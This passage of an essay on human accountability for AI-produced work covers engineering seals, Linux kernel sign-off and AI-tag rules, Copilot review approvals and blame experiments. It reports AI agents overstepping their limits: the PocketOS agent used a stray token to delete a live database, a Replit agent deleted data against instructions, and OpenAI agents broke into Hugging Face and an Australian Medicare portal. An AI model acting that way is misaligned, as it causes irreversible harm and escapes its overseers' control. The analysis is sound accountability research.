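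The profession therefore distinguished real sign-off from formal sign-off before AI agents existed. Almost 35 years before this opinion, the ethics board considered plans produced with computer-assisted drafting software and decided that engineers could seal them if they, or other engineers under their direction and control, had prepared them.

The AI opinion, Case 24-2, concerns a fictional environmental engineer whose retired mentor used to review the engineer's drafts. The engineer uses AI to draft a report on a contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checks the report's key facts against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations.

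The board concluded that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control, although it criticised the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and omitting technical citations. It found nothing inherently unethical about using AI to draft the plans, but faulted the engineer for failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing them.

It is less clear whether the engineer failed by checking too little or by designing too little. The definition of responsible charge suggests the failure was designing too little, since even a perfect review of finished drawings would not satisfy it. But the board also criticised the lack of a "comprehensive verification process" and approved of the thorough checks on the AI-drafted report. An engineer who spent two weeks verifying every dimension of an AI's plans would have real accountability by the standard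 for reviewers, but might still break the engineering rule.

One argument for the stricter rule is that finished drawings do not show which alternatives the designer rejected or which assumptions they made. A reviewer can confirm that a pipe is the size stated on the plan without realising that the designer assumed too little rainfall. The board compares using AI to giving a problem to an intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the result. An agent could do the drawing under this arrangement, but it would have to bring the main engineering decisions to the engineer before finishing the design.

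The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors puts more emphasis on review. Its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) says that engineers are responsible for anything they sign and seal, and should check that AI output is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles. It also says they should not use AI on projects they are not competent to do.

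Sealing documents prepared without the engineer's direct supervision was among the most common violations in Texas disciplinary cases in 2024 and 2025, according to *Engineering Ethics in Texas*, published by the training company PDH-Pro. Sealing such documents is itself a violation, so a licensing board can act even if the work has caused no harm.

### What each signature requires

An engineer must direct a design before sealing it. An audit partner does not have to direct every step of an AI tool's work, but must judge whether the evidence as a whole supports the audit opinion before signing it. Before signing a scribe's note, a doctor should compare it with what happened during the visit. A radiologist should form their own view of the scan before signing the report, rather than simply follow the AI's.

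People who sign off on work also need enough experience to recognise when it is bad. George Botic, a PCAOB board member speaking for himself in the PCAOB's *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, points out that auditors have traditionally gained this experience by doing basic procedures as juniors, under supervisors who explained the reasons for them. If AI takes over those procedures, new auditors may start their careers reviewing work they have never done, and Botic questions how they will develop the knowledge to review it. A future partner could have plenty of time, the authority to refuse to sign and a licence at risk, and still not recognise a contract that the tool should have flagged.

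## Approving code that an agent wrote

Most programmers have no professional seal or licence to lose. The closest they come to signing their work is approving a change before it becomes part of a program. The approval process leaves a record of who proposed the change and who accepted it.

### From a proposed change to a merge

A software team keeps its code in a shared repository, which stores every past version. Suppose a developer wants to fix a rounding error in an invoicing program. She edits a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring her edits into the shared version. A colleague reviews the lines she added and removed, then approves the change or asks for corrections. Merging makes the change part of the shared version, and it may reach customers within minutes. If it causes problems, the team can revert it, but any customers the program has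 already overcharged will still need refunds.

When a developer asks an agent to fix an error, she describes the error, and the agent edits the code and opens the pull request. She may then be the first person to read the code, although she also requested it. Review can catch only the changes submitted for it, so it cannot stop an agent that is able to delete live data directly.

### What a Linux sign-off certifies

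The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Its developers email proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. Maintainers decide which patches to accept for their parts of the kernel. Each patch has a "Signed-off-by" line with a name and an email address.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An assistant that finds a real bug must also write a fix, except in rare cases, but must never send anything itself.

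Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* summed up the policy as "humans take the fall for mistakes". Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) likewise described the person who signs off as responsible for the code's quality. Both fairly summarize the submitter's duties, but the sign-off itself certifies much less.

The certificate dates from 2004, when a company was claiming in court that Linux contained its code. Someone who signs off certifies that they have the right to submit the contribution under the project's open-source licence. They may have written it at least partly themselves, adapted earlier work whose licence allows this, or received it unchanged from someone who certified the same. They also accept that the record of their contribution is public. They do not certify that the code works.

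The Linux kernel has a separate line, "Reviewed-by", for people who have examined a patch and think it sound, but even they do not guarantee it will work. A draft resolution at Debian, which distributes an operating system built on Linux, would ask more of contributors who use AI. They would vouch for the "technical merit, security, license compliance, and utility" of what they submit, according to LWN, a Linux news site.

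It is also harder to check whether a developer has the right to submit AI-generated code than whether the code works. She can test a patch, but she usually can't tell whether the model has reproduced lines from a program with an incompatible licence, because she can't search its training data or get a reliable answer from the model about where the lines came from. By the standard for reviewers, she may have only formal accountability for the code's origin, which she certifies when she signs off, but real accountability for its bugs, which the sign-off doesn't cover.

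### A label on one patch in ten

Kernel developers began seriously debating disclosure after Sasha Levin told a conference in June 2025 that he had used a language model to write a patch. LWN reported that this surprised even the maintainer who had accepted the patch. From early 2026, the kernel's rules required anyone who used an "advanced coding tool" to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version.

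When a colleague on the mailing list questioned the practice of recording which model helped to write a patch, Corbet (2026), who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for it. Developers could find the patches a model had helped to write if a court ruled that the model infringed copyright, or if they discovered that it tended to introduce a certain kind of security flaw. He didn't know whether the record would ever prove useful for either purpose.

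In July, Christian Brauner proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", to avoid giving software companies free advertising. That would have removed the detail that both of Corbet's uses depend on. When he forwarded the proposal, Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was already stripping the tags out of patches. Jeff Layton of Red Hat wanted to drop the requirement. He argued that not everyone followed it, that it advertised proprietary models and that nobody had made clear why the kernel needed the information (quoted in Pinchart, 2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, objected in the same discussion that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas.

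On 8 October 2026, about 30 Linux kernel maintainers meeting in Prague agreed to drop the requirement to tag AI-assisted patches. According to LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*, LWN had counted 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle, of which 1,884, or about 10 per cent, carried the tag. LWN thought the true share of AI-assisted patches was much higher, and one maintainer guessed that about 90 per cent of contributors used language models. These two percentages do not show that most AI-assisted patches lacked the tag, because someone who used a model for one patch in ten would count among the 90 per cent.

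Levin, whose patch had caused the surprise a year earlier, submitted the change to the rules the next day. It was still a proposal in mid-October, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), but the current rules no longer have an attribution section. Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, and people at the meeting suggested that contributors explain this in the covering message.

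Laurent Pinchart wanted to replace the tag with another form of required disclosure. He argued that a rule makes the project's expectations clear, even if some people cheat. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied sarcastically that Pinchart should prove he understood his own work by giving up compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. Torvalds was arguing that the choice of tool matters little: "I expect people to understand what they are doing."

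Torvalds is right that the label cannot show whether a contributor understands the code. The comparison with compilers is less convincing, because a compiler translates what a programmer has already decided, whereas an agent may make decisions that the programmer never notices. A maintainer with 50 patches to read could reasonably want to know which ones involved an agent. But so many contributors leave the label off that the maintainer can infer very little from its absence.

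His own recent work shows how hard it can be to say what understanding requires. Under his direction, a coding agent, Claude Code, wrote a series of patches, their test programs and the first draft of the description, and reviewed the code. He also used AI on a reported bug in code he found too obscure to follow. A test program confirmed the bug and exposed three more, all dating from 2013. Tests like these are good evidence that a fault exists, and someone can run them without understanding all the surrounding code. They are weaker evidence that a fix is right, particularly if the same agent wrote the fix and the tests, because it could have made the same wrong assumption in both.

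LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) complains that, without tags, it will be hard to tell whether AI introduced a serious defect. It also warns that the kernel's licence, which requires anyone distributing a modified version to share the source code, could become unenforceable in the United States if nobody can separate human-written code from AI output, which copyright does not protect there. The first complaint has some merit, although tags on a tenth of changes would have been a poor guide anyway. The second seems overstated, because the kernel contains decades of human-written code that predates these tools.

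### Refusing AI code altogether

Since 2024, NetBSD, another free operating system, has barred developers from adding AI-generated code without written approval from its core team. The project presumes in its guidelines that such code is "tainted". Like the certificate that Linux developers sign, this rule concerns the code's origin. Linux lets a person certify the right to submit code that an agent wrote, but NetBSD assumes by default that nobody can. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) says that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, citing low-quality submissions as well as copyright and licensing.

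A ban is about as hard to enforce as a tag, since a contributor can conceal having used AI. But it spares maintainers an argument, because they can reject a patch that openly comes from an agent without first finding a mistake in it. The project also loses useful fixes. According to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026), from the Russian outlet ixbt, AI tools have found real vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, some in drivers that nobody had touched for 20 years. The ban does not seem to have driven away NetBSD's donors, since the project raised 120,000 dollars against a target of 50,000.

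### Can the person who asked also approve?

Companies usually have more control than open-source projects over who may approve a change. Many use GitHub, a site that hosts repositories and can block a merge until a set number of people have approved it. GitHub sells an agent, Copilot, which can write code and open a pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if the developer who gave Copilot the task approves the pull request, that approval "won't count toward the required number", so someone else must also approve it before the merge.

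On GitHub, which Microsoft owns, developers cannot approve their own pull requests. They also cannot get around this by having Copilot open the request, because their approval would not count towards those the team requires. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* says that this rule "ensures an independent review before merge". The rule treats the person who gave the instruction much like the author, which makes sense because they may have described the problem wrongly and would then judge the result by the same wrong description. But it applies only where a team requires approvals, and it does not ensure that the second person reads the code.

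The second approver doesn't have to be a person either. Since September 2026, teams can let Copilot's code review give one of the required approvals, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, and Copilot's approval lapses if someone adds new code afterwards. If a team requires only one approval and lets Copilot approve changes it also wrote, Copilot's review would meet the requirement even though the person who asked for the change would not count as a reviewer. No one who could face consequences for a mistake would then have to look at the code before it was merged.

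An AI reviewer is easier to justify as an extra check. An automated reviewer called Sashiko now comments on patches sent to many of the Linux kernel's mailing lists, and Hackaday reports that developers run several models on each patch to filter out invented findings. Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, says that Sashiko finds real bugs but also reports faults based on hardware details that do not exist. Tabba, who works at Google, considers such a finding worse than a missed bug, because a maintainer must spend time disproving it. That can't be true of every bug, since a serious security hole could harm far more people than an hour of wasted work. But each false alarm still takes time from the maintainers the review depends on.

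### Twice the merged work

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had set a target of doubling output with AI. Merged work per person roughly doubled, while the share of proposed changes that developers merged and the share they later reverted stayed about the same.

These results don't prove that the reviews remained sound, because shallow reviews could also produce them. Suppose a team used to propose 100 changes a month, merge 80 and revert two. Now it proposes 200, merges 160 and reverts four, so its merge and revert rates are unchanged. If its reviewers still have a combined 40 hours a month for review, their time per proposal has fallen from 24 minutes to 12.

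Perhaps 12 minutes is enough because the agents write clear code and run good tests before review. Or perhaps the reviewers skim each change and approve the usual four in five. Some mistakes would then go unnoticed for months, and developers might repair others with a new change rather than revert the old one. Those repairs would also count as merged work, so careless reviewing could increase measured output. Even if the reviews are as good as before, users of this program still encounter four bad changes a month instead of two.

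He and colleagues cite the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's article on audits in British universities, known for its warning that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The warning applies to counts of merged work, because developers under pressure to double them could split one change into two or add features nobody needs.

A company could learn more by counting how many merged changes needed a repair within, say, three months. It could also plant known mistakes in a few pull requests and see how many the reviewers caught. Neither measure is perfect, but a reviewer who approves everything would do badly on both.

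### Senior approval

According to press reports in 2026, Amazon had a stricter rule that required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Whatever Amazon does in practice, such a rule is appealing because an experienced engineer is more likely to see that tidy code will fail under heavy traffic, and has the standing to refuse it.

The senior engineer also needs time to review the code. If eight junior colleagues each submit five AI-assisted changes a week and she has five hours to review them, she can spend seven and a half minutes on each. If agents double their output, she has less than four minutes for each, which puts her in nearly the same position as the manager with 200 supplier payments. She would still be the most knowledgeable person to approve the changes, but she might be accountable for them only formally.

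Such a rule also depends on knowing which changes involved AI. A developer who can avoid a two-day queue by not mentioning an agent has a reason to keep quiet, much as authors do when disclosing AI use makes readers trust them less. A rule based on what a change could damage would be easier to enforce. For example, a company could require senior approval for any change that touches payments or passwords, whoever or whatever wrote it.

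### When an approved change fails

Suppose an agent's fix to the invoicing program passes review and then charges 3,000 customers twice. The developer asked for the fix, a colleague approved it after three minutes, and the automated tests didn't cover the case that failed. Under the Linux rules, the developer who submitted the code would be responsible. Many software companies would first hold a blameless incident review, in which the people involved reconstruct what happened, assuming that everyone acted reasonably given what they knew at the time.

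Supporters of blameless reviews argue that people who fear punishment hide what they did, which leaves the company unable to fix the cause. If the reviewer can safely admit to spending three minutes on the change, the company may discover that everyone does the same. They consider carelessness a poor explanation because the next reviewer will face the same queue and the same missing test. They would rather add the test, or make the program stop when it is about to charge a customer twice.

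Those who favour personal accountability reply that somebody has to understand the code before it goes out. Torvalds's demand reflects this view, as does the kernel's requirement that the submitter take full responsibility. They can argue that if every failure is blamed on the process, a developer has little reason to spend an hour reviewing a change that an agent wrote in a minute. The agent has nothing to lose, so a person must have the incentive to be careful.

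The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because a company can excuse an honest lapse without excusing everything. An approver who says "I skimmed it, as we all do" gives the company information it needs. A developer who saw a test fail, deleted it and told nobody has done something quite different, and treating both alike would be unfair to the approver. Courts made a similar distinction between lawyers who admitted to invented citations and those who lied about them.

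A blameless review that attributes a failure to "the process" can still excuse someone who should answer for it. If a manager doubled the target number of changes without giving reviewers more hours, knew how long the reviews were taking and had the authority to lower the target, then the manager had more control over the outcome than the colleague who had three minutes to review the change, even though the manager's name isn't on the pull request.

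## The deleted PocketOS database: who was blamed

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings and payments. Nobody had reviewed or approved the deletion, so no one was on record as responsible for it. The founder blamed the companies that had sold him the tools, and many people online blamed him.

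### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of a system. When some login details did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

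To delete the volume that held the live data, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed far more destructive operations. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service, and the deletion took nine seconds. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* gives the date as 24 April.

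Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too. The most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no accounts in the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

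On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete.

### What Crane and Railway said

Crane described the incident as "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", and put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. He said he had used the most expensive model and written safety rules for the project, while Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. In his view, written instructions to a model are only advice, so the systems it acts on must enforce the limits.

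His main complaints about Railway were that its API deleted live data without requiring confirmation, its tokens gave access to everything, and its backups were stored in the same place as the original data. The day before the deletion, Railway had promoted a service for connecting AI agents to its platform.

Railway replied in a blog post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He explained that the command came with a valid token, so the API treated it like any other request from the customer. But he conceded that Railway's safeguards had been inconsistent. When a person deleted a volume through the website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, but when a volume was deleted through the API, Railway erased it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and to the deletion of backups.

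The blog post also says that Railway keeps separate offsite backups in case of disaster, and that the command had only made the backups look unavailable. But Crane said that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says every token was all-powerful. Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower ones, limited to a workspace or a project, but admits that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. Those limits restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. If Crane's web addresses belonged to the live service, even a narrower token that could manage them might have been able to delete the live database.

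Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor, which made the tool, or Anthropic, which made the model.

### "100% this guy's fault"

The most viral response to Crane's post called it a "scathing indictment of AI" and also "100% this guy's fault". Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, found this harsh but "not entirely wrong". The blogger genxjamerican (2026), in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, agreed with Crane's criticism of his suppliers but objected that Crane had not also blamed himself.

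Crane later accepted part of the blame. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes him as saying, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." But he also asked whether a driver who pays for airbags that do not exist is at fault for an accident. The comparison helps his critics as much as him, because a driver can be to blame for a crash while the carmaker is to blame for injuries that an airbag would have prevented. Similarly, Crane can be at fault for leaving a key where an agent could find it, and Railway for making the consequences so severe.

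Mondaq's legal commentary credits Crane with describing a systemic failure instead of simply blaming the AI. It also criticises whoever set up Cursor without requiring a human to approve irreversible commands. But it wrongly says Railway's API accepted an "unauthenticated" command. That error matters because a host that let anyone delete a customer's data without a password would deserve nearly all the blame.

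Crane's complaint about the lack of a confirmation step is weaker than it sounds. A commenter on the programming forum Hacker News, whose post appears on Brian Lovin's website, asked where anyone would type "DELETE" to confirm a command sent to an API, and thought the program sending the command should ask for confirmation. Here that program was the agent's own software, so the check would have depended on Cursor. Railway's 48-hour delay avoids this problem by giving people time to notice a deletion without requiring anyone to confirm it first.

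Nobody at PocketOS could realistically have stopped the deletion once it began. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says Crane was monitoring the agent and could do nothing, though he does not mention this in his own post. Under the standard for reviewers, the decisions that matter are the ones people made earlier, when they had time to think.

Crane is accountable for not keeping a second copy of his data with another company. He had the time and authority to do so, and his business depended on the data. He could have learned that he needed a second copy from Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. He is less clearly to blame for the token's excessive powers, since Railway admits that its process was confusing.

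Railway had an even better opportunity to prevent the loss. It must have recognised the danger of instant deletion, because its website already delayed deletions. It added the delay to the API within days of the incident, so the change was evidently feasible. Crane's customers, who suffered much of the harm, had no say in any of these decisions.

### Why the agent's "confession" proves little

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply as a written confession. The agent claimed it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system and had "violated every principle I was given". PC Gamer took this to mean the AI knew it was breaking its rules. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes a security executive, Darren Guccione, who called the explanation "revealing" and used it to diagnose what went wrong.

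A language model generates text that fits the conversation so far. When Crane asked his question, that conversation probably included the safety rules and a record of the deletion. An apology that matches each rule to a failure fits that conversation, whether or not it describes what led the model to issue the command. The model could have produced a similar apology if shown the same record of another model's mistake.

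Some of the agent's reply can be checked. Crane says the rules it quoted are consistent with his project's rules and Cursor's published instructions, and the agent's log should show whether it opened Railway's documentation before deleting the volume. On these points, the rules and the log are the evidence, and the reply adds nothing to them. Nobody could confirm from a log that the agent "guessed" in the sense that a person guesses.

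The confession also overstates the case against the agent. The rule it quotes forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume through Railway's API is not a git command. The deletion clearly went against the purpose of the rule, but an investigator could test whether the narrow wording made a difference by repeating the task many times on a copy of the system, with different versions of the rule, and counting the deletions.

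Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks how anyone could expect a chatbot that had just made a major mistake to "accurately apportion fault". The writer adds that such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own.

The agent's confession also does not amount to accepting responsibility. A lawyer who admits to a judge that he invented a citation risks a fine or suspension, and he can resolve to check the next one. The agent loses nothing by writing "I violated every principle", and the statement does not commit it to behaving differently in its next task.

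### Replit and Amazon

The vendor accepted fault much more quickly after a similar deletion in July 2025. An agent made by Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live database from a project run by Jason Lemkin, a user, despite a written instruction to make no more changes without permission. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate test and live databases, improve its tools for restoring earlier versions and add a mode in which the agent could only plan.

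Replit sold both the agent and the platform it ran on, so it could itself add the safeguards that Masad promised. PocketOS got the tool, the model and the hosting from three different companies, and each could point to a decision made by one of the others.

Replit's agent produced a confession too. 80 Level quotes it as saying that it "panicked" when the database appeared empty, and describes how Lemkin pressed it to admit all its mistakes. A person might say "panicked" in that position, but the word is not evidence that the software was in a state resembling panic, and it doesn't identify a fault that engineers could fix. Masad's changes addressed the agent's access to live data, which didn't require knowing why the agent ran the command.

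Amazon took the opposite approach, attributing to user error the outages at its cloud business, AWS, that press reports linked to its coding tool Kiro. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) cites a February 2026 news article about these reports.

That may be correct, but "user error" covers very different mistakes. An engineer who read a dangerous plan and approved it had a chance to stop that specific action, but one who unknowingly gave the tool more access than it needed could only have limited the damage in advance. An agent acts with permissions that someone gave it, so a company could call almost any harm the agent causes user error. By that definition, Crane's token was also user error, yet Railway still found something to change.

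### Where the software's share of the blame goes

Online reactions come from people who chose to comment, so they do not show how most people would divide the blame. The mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is better evidence. In one of its four invented cases, which resembles the PocketOS incident, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server. The victim managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels.

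Participants assigned some fault to the AI system in 37 per cent of their judgments of the data-loss case. One assigned it 65 per cent of the fault because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate reason to blame the company that deployed it. Another assigned it 35 per cent but reasoned that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed this. After the researchers ruled out blaming the AI, participants assigned an average of 41 per cent of the fault to the victim.

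Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame goes to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. Their two ways of measuring it gave the figures of 73 and 27 per cent mentioned earlier. The difference is clearest in the case of the leaked manuscript, where three participants started with the same division of fault.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
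| First division | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the deployer takes the AI's whole share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| If every remaining share grows in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| One participant's second division | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Another participant's second division | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The third participant gave all 15 points to the deployer, so no blame leaked by either measure.

The absolute measure, which gives 73 per cent, assumes that the deployer should answer for everything the AI did. By this measure, the participant who chose 12, 47 and 41 leaked eight points, two to the victim and six to the user. The proportional measure, which gives 27 per cent, assumes that removing the AI should leave the other parties' relative shares unchanged. It divides each of their original shares by 85, the total without the AI, and multiplies by 100. The rounded results match that participant's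 answer, so by this measure nothing leaked. The participant who chose 25, 30 and 45 leaked 25 points by the absolute measure and about 17 by the proportional one.

The proportional measure is better for detecting whether people changed their minds about who was more at fault. The participant who chose 12, 47 and 41 apparently did not. But if the loss were 100,000 dollars and each party bore its own share, that answer would still mean the user paid 41,000 dollars instead of 35,000 and the victim was uncompensated for 12,000 instead of 10,000. The deployer would pay 8,000 dollars less than if it took the AI's whole share. A lawmaker who thinks companies should answer fully for their agents would care about the larger figure.

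By the absolute measure, blame shifted only to the user in 31 judgments, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, the figures were 13, 10 and 3. Some of these shifts may be ordinary inconsistency, because the experiment had no control group that divided the fault twice with the AI included both times. The researchers ignored very small changes, but this only partly addresses the problem.

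PocketOS was both user and victim, since it gave the agent the task and lost its own data. Any blame that shifted to the user or the victim would therefore fall on the same small company. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of incidents involving AI, lists Crane as a deployer. The experiment also had no equivalent of Railway, the hosting company, which neither made nor ran the agent, so it cannot show how jurors would have divided the fault in this case.

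### Who set the goal and who chose the means

Crane stressed that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how much this matters. British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts after an exchange with a user. In one version, the user told it to make money by hacking. In another, the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method. In a third, the AI chose both the goal and the method. Just over 50 people read each version, then gave the user and the AI separate ratings from 0 to 100.

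| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the means | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the means | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed the user much less when the AI chose the means, but whether the AI also chose the goal made almost no difference. They may have objected mainly to the hacking and cared little about its purpose. Even when the AI had chosen both the goal and the means, they rated the user's blame at almost 50 out of 100.

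PocketOS is closest to the second version, because the company set a harmless task and the agent chose a destructive method. People who knew only this might have blamed the agent more than Crane. But Crane's critics also knew about the stored token and the missing second copy, whereas the user in the experiment had only made a request. The critics therefore saw something Crane could have done differently, which should increase blame according to the path model.

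In further experiments, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both performed the same action. When the story included the developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but they did not see the AI as less of one. If this carries over to real incidents, Crane had something to gain by drawing attention to his suppliers, whether or not that was his motive.

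When the researchers split the AI into a language model and the agent software that acted on its output, participants saw the agent software as the greater cause. Crane similarly blamed Cursor immediately and left the question of Anthropic for later. It is debatable whether this is fair, because the model chooses the command while the surrounding software determines whether it can run without approval.

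### Can blaming the software be useful?

Killoran and Park's opinion article appeared on 22 April 2026, two days before the PocketOS deletion. They respond to an established view that blaming a computer is scapegoating, because it protects the people who designed the машine or chose to use it. They cite Nissenbaum's *Computing and accountability* and Florman's *Blaming Technology* for this view. Killoran and Park agree that an AI system cannot be responsible, since it lacks moral understanding and cannot make amends. But they argue that public anger at the system is still useful evidence of where an organisation has failed.

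They distinguish three kinds of complaint. People who say they don't know how a system works may be pointing to a lack of transparency, those who say it overruled them to a lack of human control, and those who call its behaviour unacceptable to a breach of basic standards. Their main example is a lawsuit accusing the insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm with a 90 per cent error rate to deny care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made all coverage decisions. Anger at the algorithm could prompt investigators to ask who kept it in use and what those reviewers could actually change.

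Killoran and Park's article is a proposal and does not test whether complaints identify the right failure. In the PocketOS case, complaints did so only partly. Headlines about a rogue agent and its confession drew attention to the model, although the quickest remedy was a 48-hour delay in Railway's API. Crane's complaints were more informative because he named the missing safeguards. The scheme also covers only complaints about AI, but the people who blamed Crane identified a failure too. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway forum thread started by sungkhum, one reply told other customers they should be fine if they did not leave a live key "in a random file like this guy did". The advice about the key was sound, although the reply was unkind to Crane and too generous to Railway.

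## When AI companies' own agents broke into other organisations' systems

In the PocketOS case, each company could point to a decision that another had made. OpenAI could not do this as easily when its agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, because it had built the models, set their tasks and run them. It was the developer, deployer and delegator, which left little to blame except the company itself and the software.

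### Who owned up, and when

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its systems. It did not yet know which model was behind the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the intrusion.

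The other case began earlier but took longer to become public. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines asked for some data and was refused. It then entered an old Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health system, and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. These contained totals but no personal details, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

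| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| When the agents broke in | Mainly 11 to 13 July | Mid-June |
| When OpenAI found out | 20 July | 11 August |
| When OpenAI owned up | 21 July, in public | 10 September, by email |
| Who told the public first | Hugging Face | The Australian government |

OpenAI sent the September email to a general address for researchers reporting security flaws. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice. The government lost time too. The message took several days to reach the national cyber security centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*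 (2026) describes emails and texts showing further delays in Canberra. These delays followed the 30 days OpenAI took to report an intrusion it already knew about.

White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in October. He accepted that the intrusion should not have happened and that the company's response had fallen short. He also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. Better monitoring explains why OpenAI noticed that intrusion sooner, but poor monitoring doesn't explain why it took a month to report the Medicare intrusion after discovering it, when it only had to decide whom to tell.

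### What the companies blamed

OpenAI blamed both its models and its own precautions. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company wrote that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards" and took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The behaviour had appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier, and OpenAI concluded that this was as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models did not pursue what their developers wanted (CyberScoop's *OpenAI*). It also conceded that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

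Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports the same of Google.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversations after the Hugging Face intrusion and found no similar cases on Australian sites. But in October its models tried to get into several government sites, and one model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

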